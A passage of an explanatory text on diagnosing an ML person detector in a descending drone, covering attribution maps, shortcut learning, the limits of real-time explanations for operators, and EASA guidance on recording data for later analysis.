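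Now suppose the pitch was −4°, so every logged value was acceptable. The record could still be wrong. For example, a 20 m error in the terrain map would put the true height at 14 m or 54 m, both outside the ODD. If the readings are right, something nobody measured, such as glare from wet paint, may have made the picture unfamiliar. Or the detector may have learned a shortcut, if people in the training pictures often stood beside painted lines. The line could also be legitimate context that helps the detector judge the figure's size, or the attribution method may have highlighted the line only because it has a sharp edge. Erasing the line from the recorded picture and comparing the effect with erasing similar lines elsewhere would show whether the box's score depends on it.

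The operator can't do any of this during the approach, because at 2 m/s the drone reaches the detector's lower limit of 20 m in seven seconds. Diagnosing the map wouldn't help much anyway, since the safe response is always to stop the descent and look at the camera picture. An operator who took the highlighted line as proof of a false alarm could even dismiss a box around a real person. Clinicians had more time with their radiographs, and odd maps still did little to protect them from a biased model.

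The 2024 concept paper states that in a time-critical situation there is "no need or benefit" for the user in a real-time explanation. EASA also advises authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. For this drone, a realistic role is to follow a practised procedure after a clear warning.

The engineer's later work depends on what the drone recorded. EASA asks for enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, along with the monitors' results. For this detector, the drone has to save the pictures, because the engineer can't erase the painted line from a picture and rerun the detector if the drone recorded only altitude and speed.
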